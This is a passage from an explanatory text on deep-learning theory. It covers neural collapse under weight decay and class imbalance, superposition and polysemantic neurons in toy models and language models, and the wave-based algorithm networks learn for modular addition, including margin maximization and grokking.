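Developers normally penalise a network's weights, not its feature vectors. Zhu and colleagues argue that penalising the feature vectors directly is a reasonable simplification, because small weights in the earlier layers also keep those vectors short. In their experiments, networks trained with either penalty collapsed, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.9 per cent with the simplified penalty and 78.4 per cent with the usual one.

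The form of the penalty matters, though. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, studied a similar model that caps the average squared length of the feature vectors. They proved that collapse is no longer optimal if the cap applies to any other power of the entries. They count this in favour of using squares, since only squares give the structure researchers observe. But this argument uses collapse to justify the squared cap, so it isn't independent evidence that the cap explains collapse.

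Zhu and colleagues tested whether this collapse depends on what is in the images by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that the images in a class had nothing in common. Wide enough networks still learned all the labels, and their feature vectors still collapsed. Narrower networks made more errors, and their feature vectors collapsed less. Even spacing is therefore weak evidence of what the classes look like. A network with enough capacity can put cats as far from dogs as from trucks, and the objective doesn't reward keeping similar animals together.

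The free-feature model also doesn't describe how a network behaves on new images. The three training algorithms produced networks that had all collapsed but differed notably in test accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed collapse on training images but found that it did not hold on test images for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Papyan and colleagues had suggested that collapse improves generalisation, and test accuracy did rise during the terminal phase in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only about a third of a percentage point, and two of the three ImageNet networks got worse. Even if collapse did improve generalisation, that could not explain why training produces it, because J contains no test images.

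Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with the last layer's weights fixed in an evenly spaced arrangement, and these performed as well as networks that learned those weights. The developers' decision explains why the fixed weight vectors are evenly spaced, as it did for the spam filter's locked weight, but the objective still explains why the feature vectors came to line up with them.

### Unequal classes

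The argument for even spacing assumes that all classes have the same number of training images. Fang and colleagues considered the case where some classes are much larger than others. The loss is an average over images, so if one class has a thousand times as many images as another, its errors count a thousand times as much. Spreading out the small classes then lowers the loss very little, and the limited lengths are better used to separate the large ones.

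Fang and colleagues solved their model numerically and found that the angles between the small classes' weight vectors shrink as the imbalance grows. Beyond a certain finite imbalance ratio, the weight vectors coincide, so the network gives all the small classes equal probability on any image. They call this minority collapse. They proved that the weight vectors merge in the limit of infinite imbalance, but their evidence for a finite threshold is numerical.

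Fang and colleagues made this prediction before looking for the effect in real networks. They then trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, after removing most of the images from some of the classes. The small classes' weight vectors merged. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with seven large and three small classes, the threshold was close to the predicted one, and stronger weight decay lowered it, as predicted. The prediction used vector lengths taken from the trained networks, so it wasn't made entirely from first principles. Some thresholds were extreme. One ResNet's small classes merged completely only at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, which left one image in each.

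Repeating the small classes' images in the training data restores some of their influence on the loss. In the model, repeating each of these images as many times as the imbalance ratio restores even spacing, and in real networks the angles widened with more repetition. On FashionMNIST with a ratio of 1,000, the best repetition rate raised one VGG network's test accuracy on the small classes from 20 to 57 per cent. But the best rate was never the full 1,000, so the most even spacing didn't give the best predictions.

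These experiments are better evidence for the explanation than even spacing in another network trained on balanced classes would be, because they changed the data so that even spacing lost its advantage, and the spacing changed as predicted. The model also predicts that, under mild conditions, the images within each class still come together, and the argument about moving them to their mean doesn't depend on class sizes.

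### Collapse in several layers

Researchers have also found collapse in layers before the last one. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that this deep neural collapse is not optimal in general, so the same explanation does not generally apply to it. Theorists had earlier proved it optimal in some simple cases: with two layers, with only two classes, or with layers that are all linear.

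Their model keeps the last L layers of a network, and training adjusts the feature vectors that enter them. It uses squared error, has no constants b, and penalizes every layer's weights. In this setting, fully collapsed class means are at right angles to one another, so ten classes need ten independent directions, or a rank of ten, in every layer.

The penalty favors a low rank. When L layers together multiply a signal by s, the penalty is smallest if each layer multiplies it by s^(1/L), and the squares then add up to L × s^(2/L). With one layer, a signal multiplied by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, and one multiplied by 1 adds 1. With ten layers, they add 6.3 and 10. In a deep network, weak signals thus add almost as much to the penalty as strong ones, so using fewer directions reduces it more than weakening signals does.

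Súkeník and colleagues constructed a solution with a lower value of the training objective. For ten classes, each class corresponds to one of the ten lines that join pairs of five points. In the middle layers, a class's mean is non-zero only in the two directions that correspond to the ends of its line, so the ten classes need only five directions. Classes whose lines share a point are 60 degrees apart and the others are 90 degrees apart, so the spacing is uneven.

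The final hidden layer separates the classes again. Each of its units subtracts the signals for two of the points and adds the signals for the other three. The total is positive only for the three classes whose lines avoid both subtracted points. For the other classes it is zero or negative, and the activation function, ReLU, sets negative totals to zero. The units' responses restore ten independent directions, enough for the output layer to identify every class.

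Súkeník and colleagues proved that this kind of solution has a lower objective than deep collapse when there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. They did not prove that it is the best possible solution, but one better alternative is enough to show that deep collapse is not optimal. They also proved that, at any optimum, all images of a class still have the same feature vector in the last layer, so the objective still favours that part of collapse.

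Gradient descent often found lower-rank solutions. With four layers and ten classes, training the model itself produced ranks between 5 and 8 in the middle layers, and a few runs arrived at the five-point pattern. The researchers then attached several plain layers to a ResNet and trained the whole network with a high level of ordinary weight decay. The rank in the third added layer was 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on handwritten digits, compared with 10 for full collapse.

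Training often ended in deep collapse instead when weight decay was weak, the learning rate was small or the layers were wide. In the free-feature model, wider layers made collapse more likely, which raised the final loss. If deep collapse occurred because it gave a low objective, we would expect the opposite.

The objective therefore cannot explain why such a network has fully collapsed layers rather than low-rank ones, because the comparison claim is false for that contrast. It can still explain why the images of a class coincide rather than remain scattered. To explain why training reaches full collapse rather than a low-rank solution, Súkeník and colleagues point to an implicit bias of the optimisation procedure, which is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others for reasons other than a lower objective. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite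 Low-Rank Bias*, extend the non-optimality result to cross-entropy and argue that deep collapse appears so often because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than the other configurations where training could settle, not because its loss is lower.

The result also casts doubt on the account of the last layer. Even the last feature vectors are unevenly spaced in the low-rank solution, as they were in the networks trained with high weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues did not formally prove that even spacing in the last layer is suboptimal, but a model that leaves out the weight-decay penalty on the earlier layers could give the wrong answer.

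### Residual connections

The penalty on the earlier layers' weights depends on the network's design. ResNets and transformers (the type of network behind most language models) have residual connections, which add each block's output to its input instead of replacing it. A block whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged, so it can keep ten directions without adding to the penalty.

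A residual network can keep its weights small even when it has to change a signal. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by e, about 2.72, using 100 layers. In a plain network, each layer multiplies by about 1.01, and the squared weights add up to about 102. In a residual network, each layer only has to add about 0.01 times its input, and the squared weights add up to about 0.01. With more layers, this sum rises in the plain network and approaches zero in the residual one.

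Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, used this fact to defend the free-feature model. As a residual network gets deeper, the penalty on its earlier layers can become negligible, leaving only the last layer to arrange. For blocks with one linear layer each, they proved that every global optimum approaches full collapse in the last layer as depth increases, with either cross-entropy or squared error. In their experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, deeper networks generally came closer to full collapse, although the results for language data include only the runs that converged.

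The proof doesn't cover every modern network. Many blocks contain two linear layers, and the weight penalty then no longer vanishes with depth, because the effect of a block depends on the product of two small weights. Súkeník and colleagues had to assume that these layers are penalized less strongly in deeper networks, and they give a dataset on which collapse fails without that assumption. They also assume that identical inputs always have the same label, which is false when a language model learns to predict the next word, since the same text can continue in many ways. VGG networks, which have no residual connections, also collapsed in the original 2020 experiments, so the theorem can't explain their collapse.

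## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated things?

A classifier with ten classes and several hundred feature entries has more entries than it needs. A language model or a large image network may have to record far more properties of its input than it has neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that neurons with a single clear trigger seem to be rare in language models.

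One explanation is superposition, which means that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The network gives each feature a direction in the layer's activation space. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If every feature is rare, though, two overlapping features are seldom active at once, and the activation function can remove much of the remaining interference. Because there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help store several features.

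### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on small networks and artificial data. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is usually 0, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The network uses the same weights to store the features and to read them back. The loss is

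L = average over the inputs of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which determines how much an error on it costs.

Suppose only feature i is active, with a value of 1. The network's output for that feature is ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ), which should be 1. Its output for any other feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), which should be 0. Without the ReLU and the biases, any overlap between the directions Wᵢ and Wⱼ would add (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the squared error. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error here, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. A purely linear network never reduces its error by storing more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

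In one experiment, networks had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions or 80 features in 20, showed much the same progression.

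### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden dimension. We assume the features are equally important and independent. Each is active with probability p, and an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1. We allow only weights of 0, 1 and −1 to keep the calculation short.

The network can store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no biases. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, for example with values of 0.7 and 0.2, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The squared errors always add up to twice the square of the smaller value.

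The smaller of two independent uniform values, t, has the probability density 2(1 − t). Its average square is

∫₀¹ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Twice this is 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so sharing the dimension costs p²/3 on average.

The network can instead use the dimension only for the first feature, with W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces x₁ exactly, but its output for x₂ is a constant. The best constant is the mean of x₂, which is p/2, and the average squared error is then the variance of x₂. An active feature has an average square of 1/3, so the average square of x₂ is p/3 and its variance is p/3 − p²/4.

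Sharing is better when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with a dedicated dimension, more than nine times as much. At p = 1, the loss is 0.333 with sharing and only 0.083 with a dedicated dimension.

The exact threshold depends on the restrictions, and it rises to about 0.63 if the shared arrangement also uses its best bias, which is slightly positive. Another solution is possible when both features are always active: two equal weights of about 0.71 make each output the average of the two values, which also gives a loss of 0.083. In a version of the model without biases, dropping a feature adds more loss because the network can only output zero for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a calculation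 by Tom McGrath in which such blending occurs in that version when both features are important and often active.

### Sparsity, importance and width

The calculation explains why the two features share a dimension and predicts when this should change. Sharing loses its advantage when the features become common enough or when one of them becomes unimportant enough. If an error on the second feature is weighted I times as heavily as one on the first, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 with sharing and I(p/3 − p²/4) with the second feature dropped. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when I is above about 0.06 at p = 0.1, and above 0.67 at p = 0.5.

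Elhage and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with trained networks. They varied the second feature's relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature is active from 1 to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination. As these quantities changed, the networks switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension and dedicating it to that feature, much as the best calculated solution did. This supports both the attainment claim and the comparison claim, though slightly less than it appears to, because the researchers discarded the worst of the ten networks each time.

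*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, 2022) found a similar division in a related model with a quadratic loss. The most important features get their own dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between can share dimensions, but only if the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large.

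Adding neurons to a layer can reduce sharing, but in a very narrow layer it can make the crowding worse. In the two-feature example, a second hidden dimension lets the network store both features perfectly, so it has no reason to share. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks dropped many features even though all were equally frequent. As width increased, the networks at first used the extra dimensions to store more features, and the number of features per dimension rose. It started to fall only around the width at which every feature had a direction. The width needed to store everything grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

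The hidden units in these models have no activation function and only pass on stored values, whereas neurons in real networks also compute new ones. When neurons compute new values, the form of the loss can determine whether inputs share neurons. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 hidden ReLU neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. With squared error, the networks computed ReLU for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 inputs. Higher powers penalize a few large errors more heavily relative to many small ones, so they favour spreading the error over all the inputs. An earlier experiment had seemed to show shared computation with squared error too, but the advantage of sharing disappeared when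 other researchers removed an unintended mixing of the inputs from the task.

### Sharing by accident

A neuron can also come to respond to several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and trace it to the network's random initial weights. They present it as an additional cause, which can operate alongside superposition.

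Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a network much like the toy model above, but with at least as many neurons as features. Each training input has exactly one active feature, and the objective includes a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activity. Like the lasso penalty, it pushes every non-zero weight towards zero at the same rate, while the pressure to reconstruct the input increases each weight in proportion to its current size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one it was most strongly connected to at the start.

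With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out most strongly connected to the same neuron. In half of these cases, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere with each other and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. In the other half, the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output prevents the interference, and the neuron continues to represent both features. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

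For 256 features, this formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The researchers trained networks across this range of widths, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula closely. Some neurons still responded to more than one feature even when there were sixteen times as many neurons as features. Eliminating this by adding neurons alone would take roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features.

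The starting weights, not the objective, explain why two features share each of these neurons. Moving one feature of a pair to an unused neuron would leave the loss unchanged, because the two features are never active together and the penalty is the same for either neuron. The objective does explain why the two features have opposite signs, since with the same sign each would interfere with the other.

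A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on never having two features active at once. The reader predicted that if features were sometimes active together, polysemantic neurons would become much less common and might disappear. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test how much this matters. The two-feature calculation suggests that both are partly right. When there is room for both features, sharing a neuron adds p²/3 to the loss and separating them adds nothing, so the objective favours separation. At p = 0.01, however, the difference is only 0.00003, so there is little pressure during training to separate features that came to share a neuron by accident.

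The penalty is also unusual. The researchers pointed out in the same discussion that, without it, rotating all the stored directions would not change the objective, and asking what a single neuron responds to would mean little. Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

### Telling an accident from a useful arrangement

The two-feature example and the accidental pairs can share the same mechanism, in which one feature makes a hidden unit positive, the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU separates them. Someone who traced the computation in the trained weights would describe both units the same way. Ablation wouldn't distinguish them either, because switching off a shared unit damages both features, whatever the reason for the sharing.

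A better test is to retrain the network with each feature confined to its own neuron, without adding any neurons. Sharing was useful if the objective rises because some features no longer fit, and at most a by-product if the objective stays the same or falls. Researchers can also widen the layer. Sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions should stop helping once every feature has room, whereas accidental sharing declines only gradually. Making the features active together more often also helps, but is less decisive because it makes both kinds of sharing more harmful to the objective.

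Repeating the training from new starting weights is of limited use for telling whether neurons share features because sharing lowers the objective or by accident. Under either explanation, different features may end up together in each run. We would also expect a fairly stable number of shared neurons if the sharing were accidental, so a stable number is not evidence that sharing lowers the objective.

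We can sometimes rule out pure accident without retraining the model. If a layer has 100 neurons and a decoder can recover 300 independent features from their activity, some neurons had to respond to more than one feature. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a decoder can recover the features, not as one neuron responding to several things. Two features stored at right angles to each other can both activate the same two neurons if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but the features don't interfere and a rotation separates them completely.

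This test requires knowing what the features are. Researchers choose the features in the toy model but have to infer them in a trained language model. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether anyone can distinguish the two kinds of sharing from a model's final state alone, and which kind is more common in real networks.

### Superposition in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain why larger language models have a lower loss. They trained toy models with different amounts of weight decay, and strong decay made the models drop most features. When they replaced it with a term that pushed each feature's direction towards a length of 1, the models stored nearly all of the features and had a lower loss at the same width. Here too, a feature can lack a direction because of the weight decay penalty.

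When a model with m dimensions stores far more than m features, the average squared overlap between their directions is about 1/m. Liu and colleagues argued that the part of the loss caused by this interference should fall in the same proportion, so doubling m would halve it. In their toy models this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. If a model instead stores only the most common features, its loss depends on how often the dropped ones occur.

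They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or a piece of one) as a feature and studied the final layer, which has a weight vector for every token. The average squared overlap between these vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m. After they subtracted the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04.

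The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training packed the vectors together because this lowered the loss. Vectors for 50,000 tokens can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The loss exponent is harder to get by chance, but the wider models were generally deeper too, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know how the loss from the other layers depends on depth. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers. It therefore does little to explain why a particular neuron in those layers has several triggers.

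Researchers often look for a network's features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and reconstruct the network's activity from a few of them at a time. Guo and colleagues note that such methods have extracted millions of directions from language models. If the models used all of these as features, they would store more features than they have dimensions. But a large number of extracted directions is weak evidence of an equally large number of features. In work that Shi and colleagues review, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones.

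Even the list of inputs that activate a neuron can be misleading. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that different concepts may activate a neuron because they share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money may simply detect the word, although a test based on meanings would count two concepts. In an older study described by Shi and colleagues, the inputs with the strongest activations formed a coherent pattern about as often for a random direction as for a real neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

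The two-feature calculation used independent features, but features in language tend to occur together, and overlap between correlated features can help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange features that often occur together so that they strengthen each other's signals. Such networks develop clusters of related features and circular arrangements. Researchers have found similar structures in language models, and the usual account of interference as noise doesn't explain them. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument from the 1980s that overlap between related concepts lets a network generalise from one to another. If so, some directions in a language model may overlap because the overlap lowers the loss, and the model might keep them close together even if it had a dimension for each.

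## Why does a network trained on modular addition use waves?

In a language model, researchers have to infer the features before they can ask why the model stores them as it does. Modular addition is a much smaller task, and researchers have recovered almost the whole procedure a trained network uses for it. They have also proved which weights do best under a particular training objective for a simplified network. We can therefore compare a mechanistic and a functional explanation of the same components.

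### Adding on a clock

On a clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the hours start again after 12. Modular addition works the same way with any number p, the modulus, in place of 12. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and one subtracts p from any total of p or more.

A clock hand does this sum by turning. It turns 30 degrees each hour. Starting from 12, 10 hours and then 3 more turn it 390 degrees, so it ends at 1. The coordinates of its tip are the cosine and sine of its angle, and each rises and falls in a wave as the hand turns.

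The hand can also take bigger steps. If it turned 150 degrees every hour, it would still stop at twelve different places, and adding the angles would still give the right answer. The wave's frequency, k, is the number of full turns the hand makes while the input runs through all p numbers. Here, k is 5. If p is prime, every k from 1 to p − 1 works. Since k and p − k give mirror images of the same motion, there are (p − 1)/2 different frequencies.

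### The mechanism in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Each input number was a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so the input didn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The transformer was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

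The trained network begins by turning each number a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Of the 56 possible frequencies, its later layers make significant use of only five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention and neuron layers then combine the waves for the two inputs, a and b, according to the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

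The output layer scores each candidate answer c with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. For the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the five cosines differ and partly cancel.

This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. To check that the network depends on these waves, Nanda and colleagues split the scores into frequencies and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. They also deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the five cosines and five sines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability.

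This is strong evidence about how the network adds, but a network could get the training sums right in other ways, such as storing the roughly 3,800 sums in a table. The functional question is why the network uses waves rather than another method that fits the data.

### Margin

The cross-entropy loss barely distinguishes between methods that get every training sum right. Multiplying all the scores by ten moves the probability of each correct answer closer to 1 and the loss closer to 0, whichever method produced the scores. But larger scores need larger weights, so a penalty on the weights favours methods that can score the correct answer well above the others using small weights.

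Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin on one example is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its examples. To compare networks fairly, one first scales their weights to the same total size. Colin Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that, in networks of this kind, as the penalty's weight λ shrinks to zero, the scaled margin of the network that minimizes the training objective J approaches the largest possible value. This happens because a weak penalty allows large scores, and when scores are large, the example with the smallest margin contributes most of the loss.

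The theorem of Morwani and colleagues is about a network with one hidden layer and no constants, in which each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² × w_c to the score of answer c. Here u and v are the neuron's weights for the two inputs, and w is its weights for the answers. The theorem assumes a prime modulus above 2, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, all p² pairs in the training data, and a penalty that adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths. (A neuron's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.) In every network with the largest margin, two things are then true:

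- Within each neuron, u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency and size, and the phases (starting angles) of u and v add up to the phase of w.
- Every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

Any list of p weights can be written as a sum of waves, but each neuron has only one frequency. To explain this, Morwani and colleagues calculated how much a neuron adds to the correct answer's lead over the average wrong answer. This amount is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w. A wave of frequency 3 in u is therefore useful only if v and w also contain frequency 3.

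Suppose all of a neuron's weight is in one frequency, with a strength of 1 in each of the three lists, so the product of the strengths is 1. If the same total of squared weights is split equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, and the two products add up to 0.71. Mixing two frequencies in one neuron therefore reduces the lead by 29 per cent. Using a separate neuron for each frequency avoids this loss, because a neuron's output and its penalty both grow with the cube of its length.

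The phase condition makes such a neuron add in the same way as the transformer. Squaring u_a + v_b produces the term 2u_a v_b. Multiplying this by w_c gives a product of three cosines, which expands to ½cos(w(a + b − c)), the transformer's read-out, plus unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phases. The unwanted terms can cancel when summed over several neurons with suitably varied phases.

### A worked case with modulus 5

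The other frequencies matter because the margin is the smallest lead, while the calculation for a single neuron uses the average lead. With modulus 5 there are two frequencies. The table gives the score for each answer by how many steps it is from the correct one.

| Steps from the correct answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

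Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer a lead of about 0.69 over the closest wrong answer. Frequency 2 alone gives the same lead over a different wrong answer. Using both gives a lead of 2.5 over every wrong answer but doubles the cubic penalty, so the fair comparison is the lead per frequency, which is 1.25 with both and 0.69 with one.

Larger primes follow the same pattern. If all frequencies are equally strong, every wrong answer gets a total of −0.5. With a single frequency, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrinks as the modulus grows, and at modulus 113 it is only 0.0015.

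Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met the theorem's conditions, using a small penalty on the weights. Almost all of each neuron's input weight ended up in one frequency, all frequencies were present, and the margin approached the theoretical maximum. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover, neurons typically had about 90 per cent of their power (the sum of the squared strengths) in one frequency. ReLU networks may not need exact cosines, since *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from square waves also reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer becomes wider.

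### Delayed generalisation

Networks trained on only part of the addition table often learn those sums long before they can do new ones. The transformer with modulus 113 soon got every training sum right but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The memorised answers already gave a very low training loss, so the loss by itself could drive little further change in the network.

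Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for them in earlier versions of the network. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400, its training performance depended increasingly on the five frequencies and its weights shrank, although its loss on training and test data hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the rest of the memorised solution disappeared, the weights shrank sharply and the test loss dropped. The waves had therefore formed well before the sudden improvement. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation it did not occur.

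*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes the slow phase as a search for small weights among solutions that already fit. Its simplest example is a linear model with three weights and one training example, with inputs of 1, 1 and 1 and a target of 3. Training quickly reaches weights that add up to 3, then moves slowly towards (1, 1, 1), the even split that weight decay also favoured in the spam filter. In this example, the even split happens to be the rule for adding three numbers. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) applies the same description to several common optimisers.

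The example also shows that the penalty favours small weights whether or not they generalise. The training example would also fit the rule "three times the first number". The correct weights would then be (3, 0, 0), but training would still move the weights to (1, 1, 1). Weight decay favours waves in modular addition because waves need less weight than a table does. Waves also work for new sums because of the nature of the task, but J doesn't measure whether they do.

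In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied the weight decay penalty, which directly tests its role. They trained two-layer networks on 80 per cent of the possible sums, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random numbers. Without weight decay, the networks learned every training answer, including the random ones, but got none of the new sums right. With a decay of 0.0001, they learned nearly all the random answers and got nearly all the new sums right. At 0.0005 they still generalised but no longer reproduced the random answers, and at 0.001 they failed to learn at all.

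These results fit the comparison claim well. A wave solution needs about the same amount of weight however many sums it covers, whereas each random answer needs extra weight. When the penalty rate is high enough, the penalty on that extra weight is greater than the error it removes. The second result also shows that a network can contain both waves and memorised answers, so the change from one to the other isn't always complete.

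*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in a similar way, as a competition between two circuits that differ in how efficiently they use weight. They used this account to predict two effects, which experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised loses that ability when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the late improvement is only partial.

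The objective explains why waves replace memorised answers, but not why this takes thousands of passes. According to the survey, researchers can produce or remove this delay, known as grokking, by changing the size of the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, accuracy on new sums improves together with accuracy on the training sums.

### Five frequencies instead of fifty-six

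The theorem requires every frequency, but the transformer used only five of the 56. If those five were equally strong, the correct answer would lead the next-highest answer, which is 16 steps away, by about 2.4, or 0.48 per frequency. With all 56, the lead would be 56.5, or 1.01 per frequency. Under the theorem's penalty, using five frequencies would be clearly worse than using all 56.

The transformer had a different objective, though. Its penalty was ordinary weight decay, which adds up squares instead of cubes. In the theorem's network, halving the length of a neuron's weight vector cuts its output to an eighth but its squared penalty only to a quarter. Eight small neurons therefore incur twice the penalty of one large neuron with the same output. If each frequency needs the same number of neurons, the penalty for reaching a given margin is about 37 per cent larger with all 56 frequencies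 than with the transformer's five. The calculation uses the theorem's squaring neurons, not a transformer, so it can't fully explain why the transformer uses five frequencies. It does show that using every frequency is a consequence of the cubic penalty, not of modular addition itself.

Other trained networks do use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on the complete addition table modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 frequencies were present. The phase of a neuron's output weights was twice that of its input weights, as the theorem's phase condition requires when both inputs share the same weights.

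The single frequencies and doubled phases support the margin account, but the full set of frequencies is weaker evidence than it looks. He et al. found that the random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate each neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, for suitably random starting weights, every frequency is equally likely to dominate. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, all 11 would almost certainly appear by chance, even if a full set had no advantage.

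The attainment claim is also uncertain for networks that differ from those in the theorem. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) summarises known results on the margins that optimisers favour. Idealised gradient descent on suitable networks converges to a point that meets the standard conditions for a maximum margin, but that point may not have the largest possible margin. AdamW, which trained both the transformer and the modulus-23 networks, tends towards a margin that depends on the largest single weight rather than on the cubic measure or the sum of squares.

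### Clocks and pizzas

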